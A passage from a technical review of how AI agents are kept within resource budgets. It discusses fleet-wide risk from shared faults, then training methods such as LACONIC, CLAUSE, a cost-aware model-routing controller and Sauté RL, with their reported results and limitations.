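If the loops have a shared cause, the fleet's total is distributed very differently. Suppose that with 1 per cent probability a single fault makes every agent in the fleet loop, and that otherwise none does. Each episode still has a 1 per cent chance of looping, so its mean is still 99.5 calls, and its overspend probability and CVaR are unchanged. But the fleet's total is now either 50,000 calls or 5 million. It exceeds 100,000 calls in only 1 per cent of runs instead of 42 per cent, but when it does, it is 50 times that amount. With independent loops, the probability of a 5 million total is $0.01^{1000}$, or $10^{-2000}$.

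Ordinary monitoring would give little warning. If the organisation ran the fleet once a day, it would have a 74 per cent chance of going 30 days without the fault. In that case, every daily total would be 50,000, half of what the average budget allows.

Making the fleet larger does not help. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a fleet in which each agent's loss has an independent part and a part that comes from a common shock. The shock has size $M$ and probability $p$. As the number of agents grows, the independent parts average out to their mean $\mu$. The CVaR of the fleet's average loss approaches

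$$\frac{M p}{1 - \alpha} + \mu,$$

provided that $p \le 1 - \alpha$. With $M = 4{,}950$, $p = 0.01$, $\mu = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, this gives 1,040 calls per episode across the whole fleet in its worst 5 per cent of runs. If the loops are independent, the corresponding figure for 1,000 episodes is about 134, and it falls towards 99.5 as the fleet grows.

Agents in a fleet are likely to share faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model, which it describes as the usual practice, can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Shared code has the same effect. Every agent that used the faulty wrapper in Hou and colleagues' example would have the same unbounded loop.

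A much milder fault of this kind reached users of Claude Code in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and each time the session lost the discount for stored text. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic does not say how much it added to their use, but it raised the cost of many sessions at once. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

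Nagaraj and Lee recommend releasing updates in stages, which reduces the number of agents a fault can reach. If the faulty update went to only 100 of the 1,000 agents before the operator noticed, the total would be 545,000 calls instead of 5 million. Running different models may not be enough on its own, because in Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents that imitate one another more strongly under stress can cause rare episodes of very high use even when no two agents run the same model. They assume this behaviour and do not show that real agents have it.

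The average can also shift. If a new kind of task or an unreliable tool raises the loop rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the mean becomes

$$0.97 \times 50 + 0.03 \times 5{,}000 = 198.5,$$

nearly twice the budget. The fleet had almost no margin to begin with, since any loop rate above about 1.01 per cent breaks the average budget.

### A cap of 200 calls

Now suppose a gateway stops every episode at 200 calls. A looping agent uses 200 calls instead of 5,000, and the mean falls to $0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 200 = 51.5$. The total cannot exceed 200,000 calls, regardless of the loop rate or how many agents fail together.

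| Cause of the loops | Mean calls per episode, no cap | Mean with a cap of 200 | Chance of a total above 100,000, no cap | Chance with a cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1 per cent of episodes | 99.5 | 51.5 | 42 per cent | Almost zero |
| Shared fault, 1 per cent of runs | 99.5 | 51.5 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Independent, 3 per cent of episodes | 198.5 | 54.5 | Almost certain | Almost zero |

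The shared fault is as common with the cap as without it, so the total still passes 100,000 calls in 1 per cent of runs, but the overrun falls from 4.9 million calls to 100,000. To guarantee a total of no more than 100,000, the organisation would have to lower the cap to 100 or add a shared budget.

The amount of useful work lost to a cap depends on what agents do in the long episodes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of studies of coding agents, reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. Agents use the extra tokens to reread files, retry, and keep working after they already have a correct solution. If most long episodes are like that, stopping them loses little useful work.

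The thorough policy is a counterexample, because it needs 250 calls. If the fleet kept its 75/25 mixture under a cap of 200, the gateway would stop every thorough episode before it finished. If unfinished episodes achieve nothing, the fleet would average 87.5 calls and complete only 45 per cent of its tasks, whereas always using the 50-call policy would complete 60 per cent. A cap of 250 would let the thorough episodes finish and restore the success rate to 67.5 per cent, but the fleet could then use 250,000 calls in the worst case.

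## Training to an average budget: LACONIC and CLAUSE

In the worked fleet, we could calculate the right penalty, 0.0015 successes per call, from two known policies. An organisation that trains a real model doesn't know in advance the right penalty, which changes as the model learns. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the penalty during training. The method teaches a language model to solve mathematics problems while keeping its answers to a chosen average length. The model uses no tools, so an episode is a single answer, and its resource use is the answer's length $L$ in tokens.

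Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write far more than a problem needs, and whoever runs the model pays for every token.

### One training step

LACONIC builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models. At each step the model writes a group of answers to every question in a batch. A correct answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training program then works out how far each answer ran over the budget $B$, as a fraction of $B$, and subtracts that overspend at the current price $\lambda$:

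$$c = \max\left\{\frac{L - B}{B},\, 0\right\}, \qquad \ell = r - \lambda c.$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a penalty weight of 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens scores 1, and a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens scores $-0.1$.

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and changes the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and the rest less likely. In the idealised form of this update, the new model parameters $\theta$ maximise the average score at the current price:

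$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r - \lambda_t\, c\right].$$

The program then changes the price according to the batch's mean length $\bar{L}$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right),\; 0,\; \Lambda\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and "clip" keeps the penalty weight between zero and a ceiling $\Lambda$. With $\eta = 0.002$, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises the weight by 0.001, and a batch that averages 1,500 lowers it by 0.0005. The next batch starts from the new weight.

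The model update counts only the tokens above the budget, but the update to the penalty weight uses the mean length of all answers, so short answers offset long ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, if half the answers in a batch take 500 tokens and half take 3,500, the mean equals the budget and the weight doesn't change. If batches keep averaging less than the budget, the weight falls to zero. Training is then ordinary GRPO, in which a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores as well as one of 400.

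### Why the cost stops at zero and the price has a ceiling

The standard Lagrangian method would use $(L-B)/B$ without the cut-off at zero, which gives every answer below the budget a bonus. GRPO makes this worse because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant that all the scores share. The $-B$ therefore drops out, and the model learns only that shorter is better. Liu and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with a budget of 550 tokens. During training, its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens on average and accuracy fell from 40 to 8 per cent. The model later recovered, but stopping the run during the collapse would have left a useless model. With the cut-off, all answers within the budget receive no penalty.

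The ceiling deals with the opposite danger, a price so high that a short wrong answer beats a long correct one. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0. For a correct answer of length $L$ to score more, $\lambda$ must be below $B/(L-B)$, and the tightest case is the longest answer that training allows, $L_{\max}$. Liu and colleagues therefore set

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}.$$

For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling on the penalty weight is $2{,}000/2{,}000 = 1$. At that weight, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores exactly 0, the same as a short wrong answer, and at any lower weight it scores higher. A maximum of 32,000 tokens would lower the ceiling to $2{,}000/30{,}000$, or about 0.07, so an answer at twice the budget would lose at most 0.07 of its reward. A higher maximum therefore weakens the penalty for an ordinary overrun. In runs with a budget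 of 1,500, where the formula gives 0.6, Liu and colleagues used still lower ceilings of 0.3 and 0.15.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the length penalty. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct and one runs over the budget. Seven score 1 and the long one scores $1 - \lambda c$. After GRPO's adjustment, the long answer gets about $-2.6$, because $\lambda$ and $c$ cancel out. It gets the same score whether the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 1, and whether it ran 10 or 2,000 tokens over. The weight matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, where it determines how much length counts against correctness. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a related problem. When a program adds up rewards and weighted penalties before this adjustment, changing one penalty weight also changes the influence of all the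 other terms. Adjusting each term separately before adding them up made the penalty weights more stable.

### Half the tokens, on average

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The training set had about 40,300 mathematics problems, and no answer in training could exceed 4,000 tokens. They then tested the model on four mathematics benchmarks, raising the maximum to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model gets right at the first attempt.

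| Benchmark | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8,140 | 3,976 | 38.75 | 34.79 |
| OlympiadBench | 5,410 | 2,448 | 51.94 | 48.96 |
| Minerva | 4,134 | 1,869 | 27.62 | 31.76 |
| MATH | 3,019 | 1,556 | 85.92 | 85.61 |
| Average of the four | 5,176 | 2,462 | 51.06 | 50.28 |

The model used 52 per cent fewer tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy. The token penalty accounts for only part of the saving, since ordinary GRPO with the same 4,000-token maximum in training and no penalty cut the average by 33 per cent, to 3,484 tokens, though its accuracy fell further, to 48.40.

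Response length and accuracy changes both vary by benchmark. A model trained to a budget of 2,000 tokens writes 1,556 on a typical MATH question but 3,976, about twice its budget, on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The small overall loss of accuracy combines a gain of four points on Minerva with losses of four on AIME and three on OlympiadBench.

Liu and colleagues chose an average budget because Olympiad problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic, and an average lets the model use more on them while the whole set still meets the budget. The same argument favoured the thorough policy in the worked fleet. Their results support it only in part. AIME answers were 2.7 times as long as MATH answers before training and 2.6 times as long afterwards, so training roughly halved both and did not shift tokens towards the hard questions. The cut-off at zero may even work against the hard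 questions, because short answers to easy ones incur no penalty. The whole penalty falls on answers above 2,000 tokens, many of which are presumably attempts at hard problems. However, the penalty does not fully explain the loss on AIME, since ordinary GRPO lost nine points there.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, give a more practical reason for the same choice. They began with a limit on every answer but replaced it with a limit on the average because RL methods cannot easily enforce the per-answer limit. Their algorithm is almost the same as LACONIC, but one difference matters for runaway answers. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one $-1$. The program then subtracts the length penalty and raises any score below $-1$ to $-1$. Length therefore doesn't lower a wrong answer's score, which is the same at 30,000 tokens as at 300.

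Neither team reports how widely the lengths vary within a benchmark, so the length of the longest answers is unknown. Some AIME answers must have exceeded 4,000 tokens, the maximum in training, unless nearly all of them stopped just short of it. By Markov's inequality, at most 12 per cent of AIME answers could have reached the test maximum of 32,000 tokens, 16 times the budget, and the true share is probably much smaller. The software enforces that maximum by cutting answers off, so it would apply even if training had included no penalty on length.

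A moving price does work better than a fixed one. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues compared LACONIC with three constant prices:

| Price | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,396 | 46.76 |
| 0.01 | 2,897 | 45.58 |
| 0.05 | 1,528 | 41.53 |
| Adjusted during training | 1,643 | 47.05 |

The adjusted price gave the best accuracy and almost the shortest answers. It also needed little tuning. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 all led to mean lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. *CAPO* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a method that changes the agents' prompts and not the model. A second model rewrites the prompts, and the program raises the price of any limit that the agents exceed in tests. The adjusted prices kept the agents within the limits in every domain, which methods with fixed penalties could not do.

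The results are worse on a larger model. After 150 training steps with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B wrote 46 per cent less than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, but it scored 52.23 against 55.00. On AIME it scored seven points lower.

### Three prices for a team of agents

An agent usually uses more than one resource, and a team of agents can use too much of one while saving on another. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains three cooperating agents with a separate penalty for each of three resources. The agents answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database whose entries are links between named things, such as a film and one of its actors. The first agent adds and deletes links in a small working graph. The second follows chains of links, turns back or stops. The third picks the facts that a language model, the reader, will use to write the answer. The three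 agents themselves are small neural networks.

For the question "Who co-starred with Brian Backer?", the agents find the film *Moving Violations* and pass on two facts about its cast. The facts use about 36 tokens of a 512-token budget, and the reader answers "Jennifer Tilly and John Murray".

Every edit to the working graph uses one unit of the edge budget. Every action other than stopping uses one unit of the latency budget, which stands in for waiting time. The selected facts count toward the token budget. The training problem is a CMDP with three limits, $\mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \beta_k$, where $k$ is edges, latency or tokens, $C_k$ is the amount of that resource used, and $\beta_k$ is its budget.

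Each resource has its own price, which follows its own average:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left\{\lambda_k + \eta\,(\bar{C}_k - \beta_k),\; 0\right\}.$$

If the team selects too much text but takes few steps, only the penalty per token rises. A single combined penalty would discourage steps as well. The separate penalties can also help an operator choose budgets. Under the usual mathematical conditions, the best penalty per unit of a resource equals the extra reward from one more unit of its budget. If a correct answer counts as 1, a latency penalty of 0.01 per step means that allowing one more step per question, on average, would add about one percentage point of accuracy.

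CLAUSE penalizes every unit used, including those within the budget. The same kind of penalty made answers collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but Zhao and colleagues report no such collapse.

CLAUSE calls its three limits "per-episode budgets". The name fits in one respect, because every question comes with its own budget and the agents can see how much of it remains. But in training these are average budgets, because the limits apply to $\mathbb{E}[C_k]$ and the price update responds only to the mean.

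A test with tight limits shows how far apart the two can be. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, Zhao and colleagues set an edge budget of 0.5 and a latency budget of 0.7, in the test's own units:

| Measure | With learned prices | Same agents' algorithm without prices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes within the budgets | 34.0 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Share over the latency budget | 57.7 per cent | 88.0 per cent |
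| Mean latency cost | 0.738 | 0.838 |

Learned penalty weights nearly tripled the share of episodes that stayed within all their budgets, but about two-thirds still exceeded at least one. Mean latency was also 5 per cent over budget. The weights had reached only 0.004, and the update rule would have kept raising them while the mean was too high, so longer training might have improved the results, but it would still have targeted only the mean. Zhao and colleagues do not report how far the worst episodes exceeded their budgets.

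The formal description also ends an episode as soon as any budget runs out. Most episodes in the test overran, so the test presumably ran without this stop.

The trained system has a mode with hard caps. The program tracks the agents' resource use, ends the search when the steps run out, and rejects any fact that would push the selected text over the token budget. It applies each edit to the graph before checking the edge budget, so an episode can exceed that budget by one edit. The token cap covers the text the reader receives, not the answer the reader writes. These caps would work equally well on agents trained without prices. Operators can instead choose a mode with fixed prices, which does not cap individual episodes.

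The prices help the agents use their budget better. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, accuracy on MetaQA fell from 87.3 to 85.0 per cent, and the agents explored 28 per cent more of the graph. When they kept the prices but fixed them, accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent and exploration rose by 15 per cent. The full version of CLAUSE also beat the strongest competing agent system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with 71.7 per cent accuracy against 68.7 and a lower average delay.

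### A controller that pays other models

The agents in CLAUSE choose the context given to a single language model, whereas other systems choose which of several models to use. *BAMAS* (2025) first selects a set of models that fits a fixed cost budget, using integer programming (optimisation over whole-number choices), then uses RL to decide how the models work together.

*Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (Jin, Collins and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to decide when to pay for help from others. This controller, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can answer a mathematics question itself or send parts of it to three OpenAI models, which are, from cheapest to most expensive, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each prompt labels the budget "low", "medium" or "high", meaning $0.001, $0.006 or $1,000 per question, the last of which is effectively no limit. Training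 changes only the controller and takes 200 steps on about 40,300 questions.

The method has no learned price. (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* gives each budget level its own, based on how often episodes overspend.) The controller earns the ordinary reward for accuracy if the question's cost stays within the budget, and nothing if it does not:

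$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r, & C \le B \\ 0, & C > B. \end{cases}$$

This rule applies to each episode separately, so cheap episodes cannot offset expensive ones as they can under a penalty on mean cost. It is still a soft limit, because the controller can overspend and lose the reward. An episode that goes over budget by a cent earns the same zero as one that goes over by a hundred dollars. The controller also loses nothing by overspending on a question it cannot solve within the budget, because a wrong answer earns zero anyway.

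Jin and colleagues report the total cost of each test set. Dividing the totals for MATH500 by its 500 questions gives these averages:

| System | Budget per question | Mean cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, low budget | $0.001 | $0.0093 | 90.0 per cent |
| Controller, medium budget | $0.006 | $0.0125 | 94.0 per cent |
| Controller, high budget | $1,000 | $0.0117 | 95.8 per cent |
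| GPT-4.1 alone | None | $0.0072 | 87.2 per cent |
| o3 alone | None | $0.0113 | 93.8 per cent |

In the low mode, the controller spent on average more than nine times its budget. The medium mode spent twice its budget, which was slightly more than the high mode spent. The stated budgets therefore did not limit spending, even on average, although Jin and colleagues describe the controller's behaviour as controllable and the low mode was the cheapest of the three on all four test sets. On AIME 2024, the low mode cost 1.506 dollars for 30 questions. That is 5 cents per question, or 0.6 cents per attempt if the total covers all eight attempts at each question. Both figures are well above the mode's budget of a tenth of a cent.

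The paper reports no percentiles or maximum costs. Its closest data on the spread of costs comes from two separate training runs, each with a single budget, $0.001 in one and $0.02 in the other. In both, the share of questions that stayed within the budget fell during training, and the mean cost rose. The controller was learning that o3 gives better answers, and the chance of a higher reward evidently outweighed the loss of all reward on questions that went over budget.

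Plain instructions sometimes affected the controller's behaviour more than the reward did. In a simpler set-up with o3 as the only paid model, the controller made no outside calls throughout training when the low-budget prompt forbade them, but learned to make some when the prompt only discouraged them. An instruction forbidding calls can still fail on a question unlike those in training, whereas a gateway that blocked the calls would prevent them on any question.

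### The guarantee and the questions behind it

Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of LACONIC ends with a model whose mean answer length is at most $B$. The proof assumes that the program has the exact value of every average and finds the best possible model for each length penalty. It also assumes that the mean length changes continuously with the penalty and never rises as the penalty increases, and that the maximum penalty is high enough to bring the mean within the budget. Under these conditions, the penalty converges to a value at which the mean is within the budget.

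They also bound how much accuracy the cut-off at zero can cost. For any answer no longer than $L_{\max}$,

$$(L - B)^{+} \le \frac{L_{\max} - B}{L_{\max}}\, L.$$

If a model stays within the average budget, its mean overspend, as a fraction of $B$, is at most $(L_{\max} - B)/L_{\max}$. Multiplying this by the ceiling $B/(L_{\max} - B)$ gives a loss of at most $B/L_{\max}$. For $B = 2{,}000$ and $L_{\max} = 4{,}000$ tokens, that is 50 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. The measured losses are far smaller, and Liu and colleagues call the bound conservative.

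The assumption about jumps matters more in practice. The fleet in the worked example violates it, because at one price the best policy switches from 250 calls to 50. Suppose LACONIC's rule set the price for this fleet, with a budget of 100 calls. Each step with the 250-call policy would raise the price by $1.5\eta$, and each step with the 50-call policy would lower it by $0.5\eta$. The price would hover around the switching point, and training would use the 250-call policy for a quarter of the steps, for a mean of 100 calls. But the organisation deploys the model from a single step, and that model uses either 50 calls on every task or 250 on every task.

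A language model changes gradually, so its swings are likely to be gentler, but they do occur. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the update adds up past overruns and can therefore overshoot and oscillate, a familiar problem in the simulated robot tasks where this method is a standard baseline. One remedy is to make the penalty also depend on the size of the latest overrun and how fast it is changing.

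Even when the price settles, the mean in the guarantee is a mean over the training questions. In LACONIC's training runs the average length stayed close to the budget. On the four test benchmarks it did not:

| Budget in training | Mean tokens on the tests | Excess over the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23 per cent |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38 per cent |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64 per cent |

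Part of the gap could come from the maximum length, which was 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in the tests. But Li and colleagues allowed about 32,000 in both, and their gap was larger. In their run with a target of 4,000 tokens, the penalty on length rose for about 150 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 450. By the end, nearly all training answers were within the target, and they averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the average budget. The same model averaged 5,873 tokens on four sets of competition problems, and 6,779 on AIME 2024, so the training curves did not predict the overruns.

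The mix of questions is enough to decide whether a deployed model keeps its budget. If a workload consisted only of questions like those in MATH and AIME 2024, the model that Liu and colleagues trained to 2,000 tokens would meet its budget as long as AIME questions made up no more than about 18 per cent:

$$1{,}556 + 0.18 \times (3{,}976 - 1{,}556) \approx 1{,}992.$$

At 30 per cent the mean would be 2,282. The length penalty cannot adjust to the change, because it applies only during training and LACONIC does not alter how the finished model runs. The mean can also fall below the budget. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a model trained with LACONIC averaged 497 tokens, less than half the smallest budget Liu and colleagues tried for it.

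## Limits on every episode: Sauté RL and anytime constraints

LACONIC and CLAUSE adjust their penalties on resource use according to the mean of a batch, so one episode can go over the budget if others use little enough to offset it. A limit on every episode does not allow this offsetting. To stay within such a limit, an agent has to know how much of its budget it has already used.

McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step episode. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars. The first step costs either 10 dollars or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can pay 10 dollars for a valuable result or do nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost buys the result only when the first step was free, so it gets the result in half of all episodes and never spends more than 10 dollars. An agent with no record of the first cost risks spending 20 dollars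 whenever it buys, so it can guarantee staying within the budget only by never buying.

An agent that sometimes overspends can still meet an average budget of 10 dollars here. The agent without a record can toss a coin at the second step to decide whether to buy. Its mean cost is $5 + 5 = 10$ dollars and it gets the result half the time, exactly like the careful agent, but it spends 20 dollars in a quarter of its episodes. Lowering the average budget makes these overruns rarer, but they stop only when the budget reaches 5 dollars, at which point the agent never buys anything.

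*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a robot moving through a hazardous area. Each moment inside uses up part of the robot's budget. Two routes intersect, and each stays within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the intersection exceeds it. The robot's position there is the same whichever route it took, so it cannot tell from its position alone whether switching is safe.

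### Sauté RL

The remedy is state augmentation, which adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. If $z_t$ is the amount left before step $t$, then

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t,a_t), \qquad z_0 = B.$$

Sootla and colleagues' general formula also divides the right-hand side by a discount factor, but they set that factor to 1 in their experiments. The next value of $z$ depends only on the current state, the current action and the current $z$. Ordinary RL algorithms can therefore treat the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ as the state.

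Showing the agent its remaining budget does not by itself decide which kind of limit the agent will keep. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same update to enforce an expected-cost limit on agents that learn from recorded data. Sauté RL (the name comes from "safety augmented") aims at every episode because it also changes the reward:

$$\tilde r_n(s_t,z_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t), & z_t \ge 0 \\ -n, & z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

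While some budget remains, the agent earns its normal reward. Once it has overspent, it receives $-n$ at every later step.

If $n$ is infinite, any policy with a positive chance of overspending has an expected score of minus infinity. Sootla and colleagues' theorem follows almost directly: if the best policy under an infinite penalty has a finite score, it stays within budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so scores higher. If a task is impossible within the budget, every policy scores minus infinity and the theorem does not apply.

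A computer cannot train with infinite penalties, so the method uses a finite penalty $n$. Standard RL theory then applies, and the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite case as $n$ grows. But at any finite $n$ a small enough risk of overspending is still worth taking, though a larger $n$ makes the acceptable risk smaller. Suppose an action brings one extra unit of reward, ten steps remain, and $n = 200$. Overspending would reduce the total reward by about 2,000 units, so the agent gains on average from the action if the chance that it causes overspending is below 1 in 2,000. A fleet running 1,000 such episodes a day could expect an overrun every two days.

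Sauté RL is therefore a soft limit aimed at a per-episode budget. The agent can still exceed the budget, and the guarantee holds for an ideal policy that training can only approach. The method is a small program wrapped around the task that tracks the budget and alters the reward, so the learning algorithm needs almost no changes.

### Pendulums, a robot arm and a hazard

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL in 2022 on simulated control tasks. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes, or 25 for one slow method. They mainly compared Sauté RL with training that uses a Lagrange multiplier and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each training update so that the estimated average cost stays within the budget.

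In one task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright within a budget of 30, and the cost depended on the pendulum's angle. Three standard learning algorithms, each wrapped in Sauté, stayed within the budget in every test episode, while the Lagrangian and CPO agents exceeded it in some. Two algorithms that learn a model of the task also stayed within the budget in every episode with Sauté, but lost some performance.

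A harder version, balancing two linked poles, is more like a spending problem because doing the task well uses up the budget. Cost peaks at 1 per step when the first pole leans 25 degrees to one side, and is 0.5 when that pole is exactly upright. Holding the first pole upright for the full 200 steps would bring the total to 100, two and a half times the budget of 40. The Lagrangian and CPO agents met the budget on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and low cost from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit. Sauté kept its episodes within the budget and had the best overall performance.

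The remaining tasks were to move a robot arm with a budget of 10, and to steer a robot around a hazard to a goal with a budget of 20. The hazard task came from a set of simulated robot problems called Safety Gym. Sootla and colleagues report how costs were distributed while the agents were training:

| Method | Arm, mean | Arm, 99th percentile | Hazard, mean | Hazard, 90th percentile | Hazard, 99th percentile |
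|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| CVaR | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the hazard task, the Lagrangian and CPO agents kept their mean cost below 20, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more. This shows the gap between an average budget and a per-episode budget, though the design of the test made it likely. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of an agent with no limit, so a method that limits only the mean had almost nothing to correct. The result is therefore little evidence of how such methods behave under a tight average budget.

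With Sauté, a few test episodes in Safety Gym still exceeded the budget. In the training figures, a small number of high-use episodes may explain why the mean is not zero. If at least 99 per cent of episodes used none of the budget and the mean use was 0.19, the rest must have averaged about 19 or more, which is close to the whole budget. In a few other episodes, the agent avoided the hazard but did worse at the task, which lowered its average performance.

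The CVaR agents were trained to limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, to approximate a limit on every episode. This failed on the arm. In the hazard task it came much closer to Sauté, with a slightly higher reward (2.90 against 2.77) but more overruns. The 99th percentile was 33, and the average of the worst 1 per cent cannot be lower than that, so the agents also missed their own target during training. One likely difficulty is that a batch of 100 episodes has only one in its worst 1 per cent, so the agent learns about the tail from very little data.

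A test without overruns does not establish that episodes will stay within budget with probability one either. If 500 test episodes produce no overruns, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a fleet would average six overruns per 1,000 episodes.

### What each part of Sauté contributes

Sootla and colleagues removed the two parts of the method one at a time in the double-pole task. An agent that saw its remaining budget but received the normal reward had no reason to save, and it behaved much like an agent with no limit. An agent that faced the penalty without seeing its budget used far less than the budget allowed and did the task much worse, like the agent in McMahan and Zhu's example that can never afford to buy.

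Hiding the budget from the agent made little difference with the single pendulum. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by the same point in each episode and did not need a record of it. Agents that face widely varying tasks cannot rely on their use being this consistent.

The size of the penalty mattered less than one might expect. These results come from the double-pole task, where the budget is 40 and more reward is better:

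| Penalty $n$ | Mean reward | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

Even with a penalty of $n = 0$, at least 95 per cent of episodes stayed within budget, because an agent that overspends earns nothing for the rest of the episode. This deterrent weakens towards the end, when little reward is left to lose. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step lies between 0 and 1. The theorem calls for the largest possible penalty, but the learning algorithm runs into these problems at much smaller values.

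Because the budget is an input, an agent can work with budgets it wasn't trained on. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those amounts, apart from a few overruns. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 reduced the overruns further. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* applies the idea to language models by including the remaining budget in the text the agent reads.

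Sauté does not prevent overspending during training, while the agent is still learning what its actions cost. If the agent pays for API calls, those overruns would cost money. Sootla and colleagues address this with Simmer, which starts with a very strict budget and gradually raises it. A controller lowers the budget if costs run too high. Their experiments suggest that this reduces violations during training but does not eliminate them.

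These tasks limited angles and time spent in forbidden places, not computing resources or API calls. In the hazard task, the robot could avoid using any of its budget by going around the hazard, whereas a language-model agent uses some of its budget at every step. Sootla and colleagues also kept the hazard in a fixed place so that the task would always be solvable within the budget. Real requests may not be solvable within their budgets. The original work also did not cover several budgets at once.

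### Objections to a flat penalty

Sauté did worse in later tests on harder tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran it on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with randomly placed hazards and a budget of 25. In 6 of the 16 navigation tasks, the Sauté agents' mean cost was above 25, so they must have exceeded the budget in at least some episodes. In the worst of these tasks, the mean cost was 40 and the agents earned no reward on average. In the six tasks that involved running or swimming at a limited speed, the mean cost stayed below 21.

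Moghimi and Ávila Pires object to both the target and the penalty. An episode either keeps to the budget or does not, and they cite a proof that dynamic programming, the step-by-step reasoning on which most RL algorithms depend, cannot optimise such yes-or-no goals for discounted problems that never end. This objection is weaker for agents whose episodes have a maximum length. Their objection to the penalty, taken from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, applies more widely. Sauté's penalty does not depend on the size of the overrun, so an agent that has overspent by 1 unit does no worse by going on to overspend by 100. The agent also learns little from an overrun about how to make the next one smaller.

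Their own method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps the remaining budget in the state but limits the expected overspend:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(C - B)^{+}\big] \le 0.$$

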